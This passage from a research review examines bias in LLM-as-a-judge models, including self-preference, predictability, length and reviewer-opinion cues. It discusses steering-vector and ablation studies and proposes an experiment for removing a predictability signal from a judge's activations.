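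Lu and colleagues control for the format of the answer and for the difference between neutral and emotionally loaded words, but not for how probable the text is, so they do not separate the axis from predictability. Zajonc found in 1968 that positive words tend to be more common than negative ones, so steering towards positive words may also steer towards common ones. True claims about the alphabet are probably more predictable than false ones too. A better test would include word pairs in which the negative word is more common, such as "war" and "armistice".

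The axis is unlikely to represent predictability alone, because it came from the model's positions on contested issues, which presumably depend on much more than familiar wording. More plausibly, predictability is one of several factors that affect the model's activations along the axis. Ablating the axis could not test this, because it would remove the judgment along with the effects of everything that influenced it.

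### Steering a judge away from its own summaries

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2025) tried to remove a judge's self-preference by steering its activations. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared its own one-sentence summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's. A choice counted as justified if it matched the majority verdict of a panel of three other models. The researchers built steering vectors either by averaging the difference in activations between biased and unbiased choices, or by adjusting a vector step by step until it changed biased choices. For comparison, they also retrained the judge on the panel's verdicts.

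The table gives the percentage of choices that each method reversed. In some tests, the prompt told the judge which summary was its own.

| Method | Unjustified choices of its own summary | Justified choices of its own summary | Justified choices of GPT-3.5's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, authorship hidden | 97 | 87 | 23 |
| Averaged vector, authorship shown | 97 | 93 | 20 |
| Adjusted vector, authorship hidden | 97 | 47 | 50 |
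| Adjusted vector, authorship shown | 23 | 78 | 83 |
| Retraining | 49 | 11 | 8 |

A perfect correction would reverse every choice in the first column and none in the other two. A vector that made the judge always pick GPT-3.5's summary would reverse every choice in the first two columns and none in the third. The averaged vectors came much closer to the second pattern, so they mostly made the judge reject its own summaries, good or bad. Retraining corrected fewer unjustified choices but reversed far fewer choices that should have stood.

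Many of the choices that the panel called unjustified may also have been reasonable. Barzdukas and colleagues had people check the panel's verdicts and found 80.2 per cent agreement overall, but only 43.8 per cent on these choices. Each choice was between two summaries, so people must have agreed with the judge in the other 56.2 per cent. Reversing nearly all of the choices called unjustified would therefore have moved the judge away from human opinion more often than towards it.

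The team did not measure perplexity, so the vectors could have acted on predictability, recognition or a general tendency to pick one's own answer. They did try a prompt that warned the judge about self-preference and attributed it to lower perplexity, much like the warnings psychologists use to test whether people discount how easily they process something. The warning reversed none of the judge's unjustified choices of its own summary, but reportedly reversed every justified one. A judge is very unlikely to distinguish the two groups that well and then change only the justified choices, so these figures may contain an error.

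### Other biases inside judges

Researchers have since located several other biases inside judges. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) tested seven cues, including citations, extra length, other reviewers' opinions and claims about who wrote the answer. Telling Llama-3.1-8B that most reviewers had found an answer unhelpful lowered its scores by an average of 1.56 points on a scale from 1 to 10.

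For three open judges, they then found directions in the activations that separated answers with a cue from the same answers without it. Adding one of these directions to the activations for an unchanged answer reproduced the bias. When a cue had biased the score, subtracting the direction brought the score back near its original level. Random directions of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect.

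A second control shows why comparing a direction only with random ones is not enough. When Xu and colleagues used the direction for one cue to steer a different bias, the effect was 2 to 2.5 times weaker than with that bias's own direction, but still 2.8 to 4.5 times stronger than with a random one. The directions therefore share something, and part of it may be a change in score, because they all came from cases in which the score had changed by at least two points. A direction for predictability could have the same problem if researchers built it from texts that the judge also rated differently.

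Mukherjee and Sitaram found a direction for length in judges' activations and ablated it. This moved their measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight overcorrection, but did not change the judges' agreement with people. Removing a preference for predictable text might likewise make a judge fairer without making it more accurate.

They also tested 50 judges on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer looks better. The judges agreed with people on only 45.6 per cent of pairs, but probes trained on the judges' activations reached 84.6 per cent. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6 per cent, compared with 50.7 per cent for probes trained on shuffled labels. The activations contained information about quality that the verdicts did not reflect. But predictability was not one of the nine features, so some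 of the remaining accuracy could come from it.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a small set of connections in the middle and later layers that several judging tasks share. In most of the models, removing these connections destroyed the ability to judge but did less damage to factual knowledge than removing a random set of the same size and type. One model, Gemma-3-12B, also lost some of its ability to verify facts. Checks like these matter because removing part of a model can eliminate a bias simply by leaving the model unable to judge.

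### Removing predictability

No published study seems to have removed a predictability signal from a judge and measured how its quality ratings change, although the methods for doing so exist. Such a study would start with matched pairs like those in a rewording experiment, in which one version of a short answer is more predictable than the other. Half of the answers should be correct and half incorrect, so that predictability is not correlated with truth.

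The next step is to find out whether the judge's activations contain a usable signal of how predictable the text is. A model computes a probability for each token, but it does not necessarily keep a running average that it can use when it reaches a verdict. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that predicts the average log-probability of the text so far from a model's activations. Researchers could train a similar probe on the judge's activations just before it gives its score. If the probe failed on new texts, it would be less likely that the judge relies on predictability, although a linear probe can miss more complex signals.

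The matched pairs offer another way to find the direction. If *h*(*p*) and *h*(*u*) are the activations for the predictable and unpredictable versions of an answer, averaging the differences over *N* pairs cancels most of the content:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h(p_i) - h(u_i)\right]$$

Researchers should find the direction on one set of pairs and test it on pairs about different topics. They should also confirm that it tracks perplexity among texts that the judge scores equally. Without this second check, the direction may partly represent quality or high scores, as the bias directions in *Inside the Unfair Judge* may have done.

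After scaling *d* to a length of 1, they would ablate it while the judge scores the second set of pairs. Setting every text to the average position μ along the direction, rather than to zero, keeps the activations closer to their normal range:

$$x' = x - \left[(x - \mu) \cdot d\right] d$$

The relevant measure is how much the ablation changes the gap between the average scores of the predictable and unpredictable versions. If the averages are 7.4 and 7.0 before the ablation and 7.2 and 7.1 after it, the gap has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.1. If they are instead 6.4 and 6.0 after it, the judge has become stricter but still favours the predictable versions by 0.4.

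As controls, the researchers could remove random directions and directions for length, formality and positive tone. Length, formality and tone are stricter controls because, like predictability, they carry information about the text. If removing the formality direction closed the gap as much, the judge might be responding to style. Repeating the test with a direction based on another model's perplexity would show whether familiarity to this judge matters.

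After the ablation, the judge should still be able to distinguish correct from incorrect answers of equal perplexity, answer ordinary factual questions and give scores in the right format. The researchers should also train a new probe on the ablated activations. If the new probe could still detect predictability, an unchanged gap would mean little, because the judge might be using the remaining signal.

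If the new probe failed and the gap stayed the same, the preference would probably come from something else. If the gap closed while the judge remained accurate and the control ablations had little effect, predictability would be a cause of the higher scores. The judge might also stay accurate on the balanced pairs but become less accurate on ordinary answers, where true statements tend to be more probable. In that case, it would have been using predictability as evidence of truth, and removing the signal would make it fairer to unusual wording despite the lost accuracy.
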